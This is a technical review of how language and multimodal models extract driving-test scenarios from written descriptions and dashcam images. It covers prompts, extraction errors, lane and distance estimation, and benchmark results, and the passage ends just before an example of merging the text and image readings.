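Scoring each part of a scene separately shows where the errors are. In Gao and colleagues' evaluation, a person compared five layers of the scene with the description: the road, the signs and signals, temporary changes such as roadworks, the objects and the environment. However, their overall quality score is a plain average of the layer scores, so a high score for correct weather can offset a low score for cars in the wrong places.

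Because expert ratings take time, Bauerfeind and colleagues tested whether automatic measures could replace them. One measure, edit similarity, counts the single-character edits needed to turn the generated Scenic code into the reference code. Its correlation with the experts' scores was 0.85 across five models, though that is a very small sample, and only 0.26 for individual scenarios. The researchers also combined edit similarity with the compile rate, but this score ranked the smallest model in the expert study above Claude Sonnet 4, while the experts preferred Claude.

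Such a measure can help shorten a list of candidate models, but Alice can't use it to check whether her own scenario is right. Extraction accuracy may work better because it compares the content of a specification rather than its characters, but nobody seems to have tested it against human ratings in the same way.

A language model can also score the output. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about traffic rules, gives a model a prompt and the resulting output, and the model returns a score between 0 and 1. It scores both the written scene and the translation of that scene into a structured specification. The translation's score depends on whether the specification matches the written scene, so a faithful translation of a wrong scene still scores high.

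The risk is greater when the same model writes and scores the scenario. If it picks the wrong "left lane" for Alice's scene when writing, it is likely to pick that lane again when scoring and count its own error as correct.

Developers can test a judge before relying on it. *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism* (Wu, 2025) presents software that alters driving scenarios and examines how robustly a language model assesses their realism. A realistic scenario can still differ from the one requested, but the same method would also work for testing how well a judge assesses fidelity to the request. A developer could take a correct specification of Alice's scene, move the orange car over by one lane, and see whether the judge's score falls.

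## Extracting the scenario from a written description

TrafficComposer's first stage turns Alice's sentences into a specification. Language models do most of this well, but many of the remaining errors are about where actors are and how they move.

### TrafficComposer's prompt

The model receives the same prompt with every description. Tu and colleagues begin it with a role: the model is to work as a test engineer for automated driving and derive a scenario from the text. Six steps follow, with an instruction not to skip any:

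1. Find the weather.
2. Find the time of day.
3. Find the road type, traffic signs, traffic light and number of lanes.
4. Find the ego vehicle's behaviour, position and speed.
5. List every other actor, with its type, behaviour, position and speed.
6. Write everything out in YAML, a plain-text format of names and values, between an opening and a closing marker.

The markers let a program extract the specification and ignore anything else the model writes. After the steps, the prompt gives the grammar, two worked examples that each pair a description with its specification, and finally the new description.

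The order makes sense because later fields depend on earlier ones. For instance, the model can't convert "the middle lane" to a lane index without the number of lanes. Each position has two fields, a reference point and a relation to it, so the orange car's position is "ego vehicle" plus "front". The grammar includes the lane index, but the six steps don't list it, and TrafficComposer relies on the image for that number.

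### Alice's description, field by field

A good reading of Alice's description would look roughly like this. The notes after each "#" show where the value comes from.

```
environment:
  weather: cloudy                 # stated
  time: daytime                   # stated
road_network:
  road_type: intersection         # inferred from the traffic light
  traffic_light: green_light      # stated
  lane_number: 5                  # stated
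ego_vehicle:
  current_behavior: go_forward    # assumed
  speed: unspecified
actors:
  - type: car                     # the orange car
    current_behavior: go_forward  # assumed, it could be standing still
    position_target: ego_vehicle
    position_relation: front      # stated, but without a distance
    speed: unspecified
  - type: car                     # "other cars": how many, in which lanes?
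    current_behavior: go_forward  # stated ("driving")
    position_target: ego_vehicle
    position_relation: front      # stated
    speed: unspecified
  - type: pedestrian              # "pedestrians": how many?
    current_behavior: go_forward  # stated ("walking"), direction unknown
    position_target: ego_vehicle
    position_relation: left       # stated ("both sides")
    speed: unspecified
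```

The remaining cars and pedestrians follow the same pattern. Alice never mentions an intersection. The traffic light makes one likely, but it could also belong to a pedestrian crossing. She writes that the other cars are driving but only that the orange car is there, so a reader can't be sure it is moving. A model still has to fill in the behaviour field, and "go forward" is the natural guess.

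### Ambiguity, misreading and invention

A model can extract a scenario incorrectly because the wording is ambiguous, because it misreads a clear statement, or because it invents a value that the text doesn't give. It helps to distinguish these failures because their remedies differ.

Alice's phrase "both left and right lanes" could mean two lanes or four, with any number of cars in each. The text doesn't give these numbers, so even a better language model would have to get them from the image or from Alice.

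If the model put the orange car behind the ego vehicle, that would be a misreading, because Alice clearly wrote that the car was in front. A stronger model or a better prompt can reduce such errors, and a second reader can catch them by comparing the specification with the text.

Alice didn't specify a speed for the orange car, so a value of 25 miles per hour would be made up. It may be reasonable, but it would look the same as a speed she had asked for. TrafficComposer normally marks missing values as unspecified and fills them in later, which it can't do if the model has already filled the field.

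Tu and colleagues checked what GPT-4o had extracted from the text for 24 of their 120 scenarios, chosen at random, and found four errors. Two actors had the wrong behaviour, and two had speeds that were not in the descriptions. This kind of check is unlikely to reveal ambiguity in a description, because an extraction that fits one possible reading doesn't look like a mistake.

All four errors concern motion, and the image can't correct them because TrafficComposer follows the text on motion. The 24 descriptions cover two or three actors each, or roughly 48 to 72 in total, so between one actor in 18 and one in 12 had an error. The sample is small, and four errors are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about one to ten per 24 scenarios. The prompt may have encouraged the invented speeds, since it requests a speed for every actor even when the description doesn't give one.

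Models invent road details too. For *TrafficAlign*, Tu and colleagues compared a model's specifications of 120 descriptions with specifications written by hand. The model had made up the number of lanes in nine of them, whether traffic was one-way or two-way in four, and one lane index and one actor type. TrafficComposer would have overridden an invented lane count because it takes that number from the image, but the *TrafficAlign* converter worked from text alone.

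### Changing the model and adding errors

Tu and colleagues ran TrafficComposer with eight language models to see how much the choice of model matters. They kept the prompt and the image reading the same, so the differences in score come from the text reading. The last column of the table below converts each score into a number of wrong nodes, assuming about 110 nodes per specification.

| Language model | Extraction accuracy | Margin of error | Wrong nodes per scenario |
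|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | ±1.2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.0% | ±2.1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 96.5% | ±1.5 | 4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 94.3% | ±2.0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | ±1.3 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 92.9% | ±1.8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 91.1% | ±1.6 | 10 |
| Amazon Titan Text Premier | 90.7% | ±1.5 | 10 |

Tu and colleagues call the performance robust across all eight models, which score between 90.7% and 97.0%, but the weakest model gets about three times as many nodes wrong as the strongest. Results from the three Llama models suggest that size helps. The top three models come from different companies and score within half a point of each other, which may mean that most of the remaining errors come from the image reading or the merging. If so, a newer language model would improve the result only slightly.

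In a second experiment, the researchers randomly selected a share of the elements GPT-4o had extracted from the text, changed them to wrong values, and ran the rest of TrafficComposer as usual.

| Share of the text reading changed | Extraction accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.0% |
| 1% | 95.2% |
| 3% | 93.7% |
| 5% | 92.0% |
| 7% | 88.0% |
| 10% | 84.0% |

Accuracy stays above 90% when up to 5% of the elements are changed, which Tu and colleagues attribute to the image. But errors in reading the text seem to grow in later stages. The text supplies only part of the final specification, so changing 10% of it should lower accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, yet it fell by 13. A likely cause is the merging stage, which can turn one misplaced car into two and make about 11 nodes wrong instead of one.

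Random changes also imitate a model's own mistakes imperfectly. The experiment was as likely to change the weather as a manoeuvre, but the audit found errors only in behaviour and speed.

### Restricting the model to a list

Other systems try to prevent errors by giving the model a list of allowed answers. *TARGET* does this for traffic rules, using three prompts. The first contains the grammar, the list of allowed words, one worked example and the rule. In the second, the model checks its draft against the rule and corrects any inconsistencies. In the third, it replaces unlisted words with the closest listed ones.

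The test used 98 rules from the Texas driver's handbook. With the first prompt alone, GPT-4 got every field right for 71 of them. The self-check raised this to 73, and matching the words to the list raised it to 90. Most of the errors fixed were apparently in GPT-4's choice of words rather than its understanding of the rule. The self-check's small gain is unsurprising, since the model was judging its own work.

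The choice of model mattered more than either addition. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 got only about 30 rules fully right. GPT-3.5 chose the correct relation, such as "front" or "behind", in 70% of cases, compared with 98.5% for GPT-4 with all three prompts.

GPT-4's remaining errors show what a list can't fix:

- When a rule mentioned only that vehicles were changing lanes, the model sometimes failed to infer that the road had several lanes.
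- It sometimes confused what a vehicle was doing with what the rule required it to do next.
- It sometimes recorded that the intersection was in front of the ego vehicle, where the grammar requires that the ego vehicle is behind the intersection. Both describe the same scene, but the program that builds the simulation expects only the second form.

*Text2Scenario* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extends the list into a six-layer repository of components: the road, its markings and signs, temporary changes such as cones, the other road users, the weather and time, and the ego vehicle. The model selects components that fit the description, and a program joins the matching pieces of OpenSCENARIO code.

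The prompt again starts with a role and worked examples. It then shows the model how to reason through a difficult phrase by breaking it up and considering each term. One such phrase is "unprotected left turn", for which a model may choose "decelerate" where a person would choose "yield". The model then checks its answer against the text and the repository. The system runs the whole process ten times and keeps the most common answer. This removes occasional errors, but if the model misunderstands a phrase in most of the runs, the system keeps the wrong answer.

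Cai and colleagues tested the system on 92 descriptions, taken from American pre-crash scenarios, Chinese test protocols and texts by testing experts. With GPT-4, accuracy averaged 92% across all fields. The model identified signs, weather and vehicle types almost perfectly, but its accuracy for other road users was only 83% on their positions, 77% on lane changes and lane keeping, and 74% on speed-related actions such as braking and yielding.

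One description had a vehicle cutting in from a lane of stationary traffic. A person would picture a row of waiting cars, but the model sometimes produced only one car. Cai and colleagues found that models usually got such cases right when the prompt contained a similar example, but a developer has to foresee the problem to include one.

Like the first prompt in *TARGET*, theirs lets the model create a new element if nothing in the repository fits. An invented element has no matching code, and the researchers found that this was the typical reason the simulator couldn't read a file. With GPT-4, 87% of the system's scenarios could run. Nearly all of the scenarios written by human experts could run, but the experts took over ten minutes per scenario on average, compared with about 55 seconds for the system.

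Fifteen students watched recordings of 23 of the scenarios and rated how well each matched its description, giving an average of 0.97 out of 1. As with AC3R, people who watched the finished simulations rated them much higher than you would expect from the field-by-field scores for behaviour.

### Crash reports

Crash reports are longer than Alice's description and contain much that a simulator doesn't need. They are also narratives, so the order of events matters. SoVAR and LeGEND, both from 2024, use GPT-4 but handle these difficulties differently.

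For SoVAR, Guo and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each layer of the scenario (the environment, the road and the moving objects). The instructions define each field and add rules for difficult cases. For example, a crash near an intersection counts as an intersection crash. Under another rule, if a driver intended to do something, such as turn right, but was hit before they could, the model must leave that action out. Otherwise the simulated car would start turning, and the vehicles might collide at the wrong angle or miss each other.

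The researchers ran GPT-4 on 150 reports with and without these instructions. With them, accuracy rose from 55% to 76% on the vehicles' actions and from 76% to 93% on the number of lanes. The instructions made little difference to accuracy on the starting lanes, which rose from 73% to 77%, or on the type of collision, where it was already 90%. Clear definitions seem to help most where it would otherwise be unclear what to record, and less where the model has to infer a lane from a narrative. Accuracy on weather was unexpectedly low, at 77% even with the instructions, and Guo and colleagues don't explain why.

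*LeGEND* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between two calls to the model. The first call turns the report into a short sequence of events, listing what each vehicle was doing at the start and then each interaction between a pair of vehicles, in order. In one report, a car hits a second car while changing lanes, and the second car swerves into a third. The sequence has an entry for the first two cars and then one for the second and third. The model may use only a few verbs, such as "brake" and "swerve left". A program checks the format, including that each interaction has exactly two vehicles, and has the model try again if there is an error. The second call converts the sequence into a test script.

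To test whether the intermediate step helps, Tang and colleagues compared the full system with a version that wrote the script directly from the report. Both used the same reports and 1,400 simulations. The full system found 11 types of collision and the direct version two. This is a measure of how many problems the tests exposed, not of how closely they matched the reports. More direct evidence comes from nine reports for which only the full system had found a new type of collision. Three of the researchers examined what the direct version had done with them:

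- In one case, the manoeuvres started in the wrong order.
- In two, the script contained unnecessary manoeuvres.
- In the other six, it either lacked a manoeuvre needed for the crash or gave ranges of values that didn't fit the interaction.

Even with the intermediate step, the model added actions that weren't in the crash reports. Ten graduate students compared the system's output with five reports. They generally agreed that the road and the vehicles' initial actions were correct, but they were less sure about the interactions in two cases. Their comments showed that the model had added actions where the report didn't describe any. Tang and colleagues consider this consistent with their design because they wanted a wide variety of tests, but it would be an error for someone trying to reproduce a particular crash.

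*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) describes a later system that rewrites the report before extracting anything from it. One model shortens the narrative to the details needed for a scenario, and a second builds the scenario from the shorter text. The first model also changes some details to suit the simulator and replaces narratives that the simulator can't reproduce. This avoids later failures, but the scenario can differ from the crash even if it matches the rewritten text perfectly, so a fair check has to compare it with the original report.

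Three of these systems have published separate results for the road, the placement of vehicles and their behaviour.

| System and texts | Road | Placement | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARGET, 98 traffic rules | 98% to 100% | 98.5% | 98% |
| Text2Scenario with GPT-4, 92 descriptions | 95% to 100% | 83% for other road users | 74% to 83% for other road users |
| SoVAR, 150 crash reports | 93% to 100% | 77% for starting lanes, 92% for directions of travel | 76% |

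TARGET probably scored high largely because its texts are traffic rules, which are short and usually involve only one other road user. In the two harder tests, the road was clearly easier to extract than the actors' behaviour. Writers tend to name a road directly, as an intersection or a four-lane street, but they often leave the reader to infer a manoeuvre from context.

Newer results are better but follow the same pattern. Safa and colleagues reached 100% for the environment and the road on their 50 crash reports, and 99% overall. They found behaviour harder to extract, partly because the arrows in police sketches can be ambiguous. Their model used the sketches as well as the text, while SoVAR used only the text, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

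### Whether the model should fill gaps

Developers have to decide how much the model may add to the text. Guo and colleagues have GPT-4 extract only what is in the report and use default values to fill the gaps. This makes the result easier to check, because every extracted value should have a basis in the text.

However, a model barred from making any inferences would get some scenes wrong. A rule about changing lanes implies a road with several lanes, and a lane of stationary traffic implies several cars, even if the text doesn't use the grammar's words for them. An invented speed is different because nothing in the text supports it.

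*PlannerForge* limits what the model can invent by giving it a fixed set of fields to fill in. If the model omits a value or writes one that isn't allowed, the program substitutes a default or reports an error. This catches a traffic density of "heavy" when the options are low, medium and high, but not "high" when the user wanted "low", because both are valid. If the program substitutes a default silently, the user may never learn that it replaced part of the request. Tang and colleagues keep a numerical range from the model only if it is valid and more precise than the default.

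At the other extreme, the model can expand a short request into a full scene, as in OmniTester, the system described in *Multimodal Large Language Model Driven Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). If a user requests, for example, five scenarios with a fork in the road, the model first writes a detailed description of each, including street names, lane counts and trees that block the view. Later steps build the roads and traffic from these descriptions.

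Without the expansion step, the system produced nearly identical road networks, each with the same four points and six road segments in slightly different positions, though it didn't fail more often. Inventing details is useful here because the user has asked for variety and left the details open.

Having the model expand the user's description makes accuracy harder to measure. OmniTester had the right number of lanes and vehicles in 90% to 100% of its scenarios, but Lu and colleagues checked those counts against the model's expanded descriptions. If the model decided that a street had three lanes and then built three, the result counted as correct, even though the user had never mentioned three lanes. When the researchers reconstructed a real crash, they skipped the expansion and used the text of the crash report.

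Alice's request falls between these cases, because she has a particular scene in mind but probably doesn't care about every detail. A practical solution would be to record where each value in the specification came from, as the notes in her example do. She could then check the few inferred and assumed values without rereading everything. TrafficComposer's "unspecified" label already does part of this, but it only works if the language model leaves the field empty, and in the audit the model filled it in for two actors.

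## Reading lanes and actor positions from a dashcam image

A tool can use Alice's reference image to fill in details missing from her text. It can run separate vision models for objects and lane lines and combine their output with a fixed rule, as TrafficComposer does, or it can ask a multimodal model to describe the whole image. Distance is hard to estimate with either method, because a small error in the image can shift a distant car's estimated position by ten metres or more.

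### Boxes, lines and a fixed rule

TrafficComposer's object detector, YOLOv10, draws a labelled box around each object it recognises. Tu and colleagues use it for 11 types of object: pedestrians, six kinds of vehicle, traffic lights, traffic signs, parking meters and fire hydrants. A second model, CLRNet, traces the painted lines between lanes. A short program then works out which lane each box is in.

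Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *iFinder*, spell out a rule of this kind for a system that analyses dashcam videos. They take the middle of the box's bottom edge, which is roughly where a vehicle meets the road, and find the two lane lines on either side of it. For the ego vehicle, they use the middle of the image's bottom edge. The rule amounts to counting lines:

```
foot     = middle of the bottom edge of the actor's box
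lane     = number of lane lines to the left of foot
ego_lane = number of lane lines to the left of the image's bottom centre
```

Alice's five-lane road has six lines, including the two edges. The ego vehicle and the orange car each have three lines to their left, and the car in the next lane to the left has two. Subtracting one from each count gives the lane indices 2, 2 and 1 in her specification.

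The effect of a missed line depends on which line it is. If CLRNet misses the left edge of the road, the count of lines to the left of each vehicle drops by one, and the vehicles keep their positions relative to each other. If it misses the line just to the left of the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle and the car in the lane to its left both have a count of two. The specification then puts a second car directly ahead of the ego vehicle, although the photograph shows that car in the next lane.

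Dashcam lenses also bend straight lines, so Yao and colleagues correct each frame for distortion before looking for lanes.

On the reference images, YOLOv10 has a precision of 98.7%, meaning that nearly all the objects it reports are real. Precision doesn't account for the objects a detector misses, unlike recall, which is the share of real objects it finds. CLRNet's published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are 80.47 out of 100 on CULane and 96.12 on LLAMAS, another lane-detection benchmark. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 80 would mean that CLRNet misses one line in five and that one in five of the lines it draws is wrong.

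The CULane score is probably more relevant, since some of the reference images come from CULane. At that rate, CLRNet would find all six of Alice's lines only about a quarter of the time, assuming it misses lines independently. TrafficComposer's 97.0% accuracy suggests that lane detection works much better than this on the 120 scenes. A line that is slightly out of place can also fail a benchmark's test but still put every car in the correct lane.

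The fixed list of object types is a more basic limit. Traffic cones and deer aren't on it, so they would appear in the specification only if the text mentioned them. The boxes also don't give a vehicle's colour, so Yao and colleagues cut out each box and show it to a multimodal model to get the colour.

### Asking a multimodal model to describe the frame

TrafficAlign uses a multimodal model to interpret the whole image. Tu and colleagues use GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025, to describe single frames from driving videos in ordinary English, and GPT-5 to convert each description into a specification. A multimodal model can describe objects outside a fixed list of types, and TrafficAlign's scenarios for Yellowstone National Park include bison and deer.

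The prompt has 13 steps, which cover the weather and road first and the actors later. Many of its instructions define terms or rule out particular mistakes:

- The model must decide whether the road is one-way from visible evidence, such as oncoming vehicles, and must not assume two-way traffic by default.
- It counts only the lanes in the ego vehicle's direction.
- It scans the near, middle and far parts of the image, and the left, centre and right. It includes actors that are only partly visible but none without visual evidence.
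- It may not place any actor behind the ego vehicle, because the camera faces forward.
- To describe a position, it first decides which lane the actor is in, then whether the actor is ahead or alongside. "Front" always means the same lane.

Clear definitions helped GPT-4 extract facts from crash reports, and they may well help here. Other instructions encourage guessing. The model has to give every actor a speed in kilometres per hour, although a still image doesn't show speed. The prompt suggests 30 to 50 for normal city traffic. If the number of lanes is unclear, the model must estimate it. In the final description it must write "is" instead of "appears", so GPT-5 can't distinguish guesses from observations when it converts the description.

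The prompt is also inconsistent about lanes. It says to count only the lanes in the ego vehicle's direction, but its worked example gives six for a road with three lanes each way. It also assigns index −1 to the leftmost oncoming lane without specifying whose left. Elsewhere it defines left as the ego driver's left, which would make −1 the lane at the far kerb. But an example in the separate prompt for GPT-5 gives index −2 to a vehicle parked at the far kerb of two oncoming lanes, which implies the opposite. A model could reasonably follow either reading, and the two readings number the oncoming lanes in opposite orders.

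After the conversion, a program checks the specification for missing fields. If several essential fields are empty, such as both the weather and the time of day, it discards the frame, which often shows a title screen rather than a road. If only some details are missing, such as an actor's position, it adds a note to the original prompt saying what is missing and has the model describe the frame again.

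This check finds missing information but not errors, so a specification that put the orange car in the wrong lane would still pass. It also encourages guessing, because the model has to try again if it leaves an uncertain position blank, but not if it makes one up.

The published tests of TrafficAlign don't establish how accurately the model reads frames. Six graduate students gave its generated scenarios average scores above 4.5 out of 5 for how likely they were to occur in a given place, but the students didn't compare descriptions with images. The scenarios also caused more collisions than those from earlier methods, but collision counts don't measure reading accuracy either. For future versions, Tu and colleagues suggest using specialised vision models to extract the visual details and leaving the higher-level reasoning to the language model.

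### Missed actors

GPT-4o produced incomplete scenes in 41 of 120 cases, and TrafficComposer in 8. If each tool were as likely to miss one actor as another, GPT-4o would have missed about one actor in 19, and TrafficComposer about one in 110. The more actors a scene has, the more likely it is to be incomplete. At GPT-4o's rate, about 24% of scenes with five actors would be incomplete, compared with 68% of scenes with 21 actors.

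Tu and colleagues ran TrafficComposer with ten object detectors from the YOLO family to test how much the choice of detector affects accuracy. Accuracy rose from 94.1% with YOLOv3, released in 2018, to 97.0% with the default version of YOLOv10. The smallest YOLOv10, which has less than a tenth of the default version's parameters, reached 96.1%. In a specification of about 110 nodes, these accuracies amount to six or seven wrong nodes with YOLOv3 and about three with the default YOLOv10.

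The researchers did not swap the lane detector in the same way, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. CLRNet's score on CULane suggests, however, that lane detection could be the weaker part.

They also deleted a share of the actors that YOLOv10 had found and ran the rest of TrafficComposer as usual.

| Share of detected actors removed | Reported detection precision | Extraction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
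| None | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| 1% | 89.9% | 92.9% |
| 3% | 87.8% | 91.1% |
| 5% | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| 10% | 74.0% | 76.8% |

The reported precision drops by nearly nine points when only 1% of the actors are removed, which is odd. Deleting boxes at random should lower recall, because the tool misses more actors, but it should leave precision roughly unchanged, because the remaining boxes are as likely to be correct as before. Tu and colleagues may have used "precision" to mean the share of actors found, but then removing 1% of them should lower it by about one point.

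Accuracy also falls more than the number of removed actors would suggest. With 7.8 actors per scene, removing 1% takes away less than a tenth of an actor on average, or just under one node. That should lower accuracy by less than a point, but it fell by 4.1 points. After this first drop, both columns fall by about 1.8 points for each further 1% removed. The stated rates may not match the share of actors that the researchers actually removed. It is believable that missing actors lower accuracy, but a developer shouldn't use the table to predict how far accuracy would fall at a given miss rate.

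The experiment also covers only missing actors, so it doesn't show what happens when the detector reports a car that isn't there or the program puts a real one in the wrong lane.

### What makes lanes and actors hard to read

Lane lines are often hard to see because the paint has worn away or heavy traffic covers it. In *RoadBench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 multimodal models on road markings, partly with photographs from in-vehicle cameras in Chinese cities. They name low light and congestion as particular difficulties in these photographs. In some of their eight tasks, which include counting lanes and reading which way each lane leads, models did worse than random guessing or a simple rule.

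Alice's ego vehicle faces a green light at a junction, where there may be no lines to detect because lane markings usually end at the stop line. Under Yao and colleagues' rule, lanes reach only as far up the image as the highest detected marking. A car in the middle of the junction would be above that point and so belong to no lane. A program could extend the lines across the junction, but this works only if the lanes continue straight on the other side.

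A lane line also doesn't show which way the traffic beside it is moving. Alice's five-lane road would have the same number of lines whether it was one-way or had two lanes of oncoming traffic. TrafficComposer's grammar has no field for an actor's direction of travel, so an oncoming car and one moving with the ego vehicle can have identical entries. Yao and colleagues use a separate model to estimate which way each vehicle is facing. When they left out orientation, their system's accuracy in explaining accidents fell by about 4.5%, compared with about 2.7% when they left out distance or lane position. Explaining an accident is a different task from rebuilding a scene, but the result suggests that the specification should include orientation.

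Vehicles can also hide one another. If a van completely hides a car, neither a detector nor a multimodal model can detect it. If the van covers only the car's lower half, the detector may find the car but draw the bottom of its box at the van's roof. The rule then measures the car's position from a point well above the road, which makes the car seem further away than it is.

Distant vehicles are small and easy to miss, and the lane lines near them appear close together. A forward-facing camera also shows nothing behind the ego vehicle. If Alice wanted to test whether the driving system changes lanes safely when a car is approaching from behind, she would have to describe that car in the text.

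### Why a lane is not a distance

A lane index gives an actor's position across the road but not along it. A car 10 metres ahead and another 60 metres ahead in the same lane have the same index. The car lower in the image is closer, so the program can order them by distance, but calculating the distances in metres requires more geometry.

On a flat road, with a level camera, the distance follows from how far below the horizon the car meets the road:

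```
Z = f h / (y − y0)
```

Z is the distance to the car in metres, and h is the height of the camera above the road. The focal length f, in pixels, describes how strongly the lens magnifies. The car's tyres touch the road at image row y, and the horizon is at row y0, with rows counted from the top. The formula comes from similar triangles. A point on the road is h metres below the camera, and this drop takes up fewer pixels the further away the point is.

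Suppose that f is 1000 pixels and h is 1.4 metres, so f h is 1400. A car 40 metres away meets the road 35 pixels below the horizon, and a car 80 metres away meets it 17.5 pixels below. If the detector draws the bottom of each box two pixels too high, the estimated distances become 1400 / 33, or about 42 metres, and 1400 / 15.5, or about 90 metres. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance.

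A small tilt of the camera causes a larger error. With this lens, one degree of pitch shifts the image by about 17.5 pixels. The table shows the distance the program calculates if the camera tilts but the program keeps using the old horizon.

| True distance | Box two pixels too high | Camera tilted down by one degree | Camera tilted up by one degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 15 m | 18 m | 13 m |
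| 40 m | 42 m | 80 m | 27 m |
| 80 m | 90 m | No usable answer | 40 m |

When the camera tilts down, the point where the car 80 metres away meets the road rises in the image almost to where the horizon was before the tilt, and the formula gives a distance of many kilometres. A car's nose dips when it brakes, so this error is likely in frames that show a dangerous moment. A hill ahead causes a similar error because the road is no longer flat.

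Lane lines can partly correct for the tilt. Parallel lines on a flat, straight road appear to meet at the horizon, so a program can use them to find y0 again in each image. This does not correct the error of a few pixels in the box.

By the same numbers, finding the lane is easier than estimating distance. A lane 3.5 metres wide takes up about 44 pixels at a distance of 80 metres. The detector would have to misplace a centred car by 22 pixels sideways to put it in the next lane, but a vertical error of two pixels is enough to change its estimated distance by 10 metres. At 30 miles per hour, the ego vehicle covers 10 metres in about three-quarters of a second, so a specification can have every lane index right and still describe a different test.

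TrafficComposer doesn't calculate distance because its grammar has no field for it. Yao and colleagues use a depth model, which estimates the distance at every pixel, and average its values over the outline of each vehicle, so they don't need to find the exact row where the tyres touch the road.

Depth models can also help multimodal models judge distance. *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (Gholami, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about images from several cameras mounted on one vehicle. Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the distance from the vehicle to an object with a root mean squared error of 10.7 metres. This measure is a kind of average that gives extra weight to large mistakes. The error fell to 6.6 metres, still longer than most cars, when the researchers gave Gemini a written list of the objects' coordinates, which they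 had produced with an object detector and a depth model.

People also find distances hard to judge. In the multiple-choice version, they chose the right distance to the ego vehicle 78% of the time, compared with 51% for both Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. For the distance between two other objects, people were right only 57% of the time. So Alice could easily confirm that the orange car is in the ego vehicle's lane, but might struggle to say whether it is 15 or 20 metres ahead.

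A newer model still has this problem. In *DM-KG* (2026), a study that used street-view images, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 56.3% of distance estimates. Adding explicit depth information reduced the average relative error from about 37% to 31% but didn't raise the success rate. *DM-KG* notes that errors in the estimated focal length add to errors in depth. In the formula above, a focal length 10% too high puts every car 10% too far away. This is a problem for footage from the internet, where the camera is usually unknown.

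### Tests of spatial reasoning

Even when a lane detector has traced the lines, a multimodal model may not reliably work out how the lanes are arranged. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Are VLMs Ready for Lane Topology Awareness in Autonomous Driving?*. They gave models the camera's view and a view of the road from above with the lanes already drawn. GPT-4o correctly judged whether one stretch of lane was to the left or right of another only 68% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 75% of the time. Many of the open models scored 40% to 60%, where guessing gave 35%.

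The fixed rule avoids this problem because counting lines gives the correct order whenever the lines are correct. A tool that uses a multimodal model to read the image could still leave this step to a program.

Other tests with driving images point to counting and positions as the weak areas:

- Gholami and colleagues asked where one object was from the point of view of another. People answered every question correctly, while GPT-4o was right 48% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 49%. The detector and depth model raised Gemini's result to 67%.
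- *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested 15 open models. On questions about a single image, the best score out of 100 was 74 for saying whether an object was present, but only 39 for counting objects and 42 for counting those within a given range of distances.
- In *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 94.0 on reasoning about driving, slightly above the human score of 93.2. It was well behind people at identifying the key objects, with 73.5 against 90.1, and on questions that involved several camera views, with 76.7 against 94.1.

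A low score in such tests doesn't always mean poor vision. When the models in *DriveHierarchy* had to mark an object's location in the image, 13 of them scored below 6 and the other two above 60. A gap that wide may mean that many models wrote their coordinates in a format the scoring program didn't expect. The same mismatch could occur when a developer connects a model to a scenario tool, so it helps to draw the model's boxes on a few images before relying on its coordinates.

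The strongest 2026 models do much better on general images, but perception is still their most common source of error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, 316 of them with an image. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. In 16% of the cases where a model failed a question, the error involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapping another.

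These are shares of the mistakes, so they don't show how often a model would misread Alice's image. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and a language model classified the errors. But these kinds of mistake matter in a driving scene. More than half of the counting errors were near misses, typically off by one, and miscounting lanes by one can be enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

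Their results also bear on three common ways to make a model more reliable. The first is to have it reason for longer. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks. TrafficAlign's step-by-step instructions may therefore help the model fill in the fields more than they help it see the cars.

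Running the model several times and keeping the most common answer, as Cai and colleagues did with text, would only partly help. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time. Rerunning TrafficComposer's vision models would not help at all, because they always produce the same output for a given image.

Asking a second model is also an unreliable check, because different models often fail on the same image. In one set of four similar spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, the eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra all failed the same 16% of the 2,876 items in all three runs.

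A person may be the better second reader. In Kelly and colleagues' human tests, people were most accurate on vision questions, the category where the models were least accurate. The separate vision models make this check easy, because a tool can draw their boxes, lane lines and lane indices over the photograph. Alice would probably notice a missing box or lane line at once. A written description such as TrafficAlign's would take her longer to check, because she would have to match each sentence to a car in the image.

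## Merging the text reading with the image reading

TrafficComposer now has two partial specifications of Alice's scene, one from her sentences and one from the photograph. A short program combines them by fixed rules. For each field, Tu and colleagues chose in advance which reading to use when the two differ, based on which kind of input expresses that detail more directly.

### The rules, field by field

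The weather, time of day, road type, traffic signs and traffic light come from the text, because one word such as "rainy" is more reliable than an inference from an image. Each actor's type and movement also come from the text. The number of lanes and each actor's position come from the image.

These priorities matter only when both readings have a value for a field. If Alice had forgotten to mention the traffic light, the program would use the one in the image. The program marks a field as unspecified only if both readings leave it empty.

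Suppose that the photograph also shows a red pedestrian signal, and that the image reading has mistaken it for the light facing the ego vehicle. The merge then looks like this:

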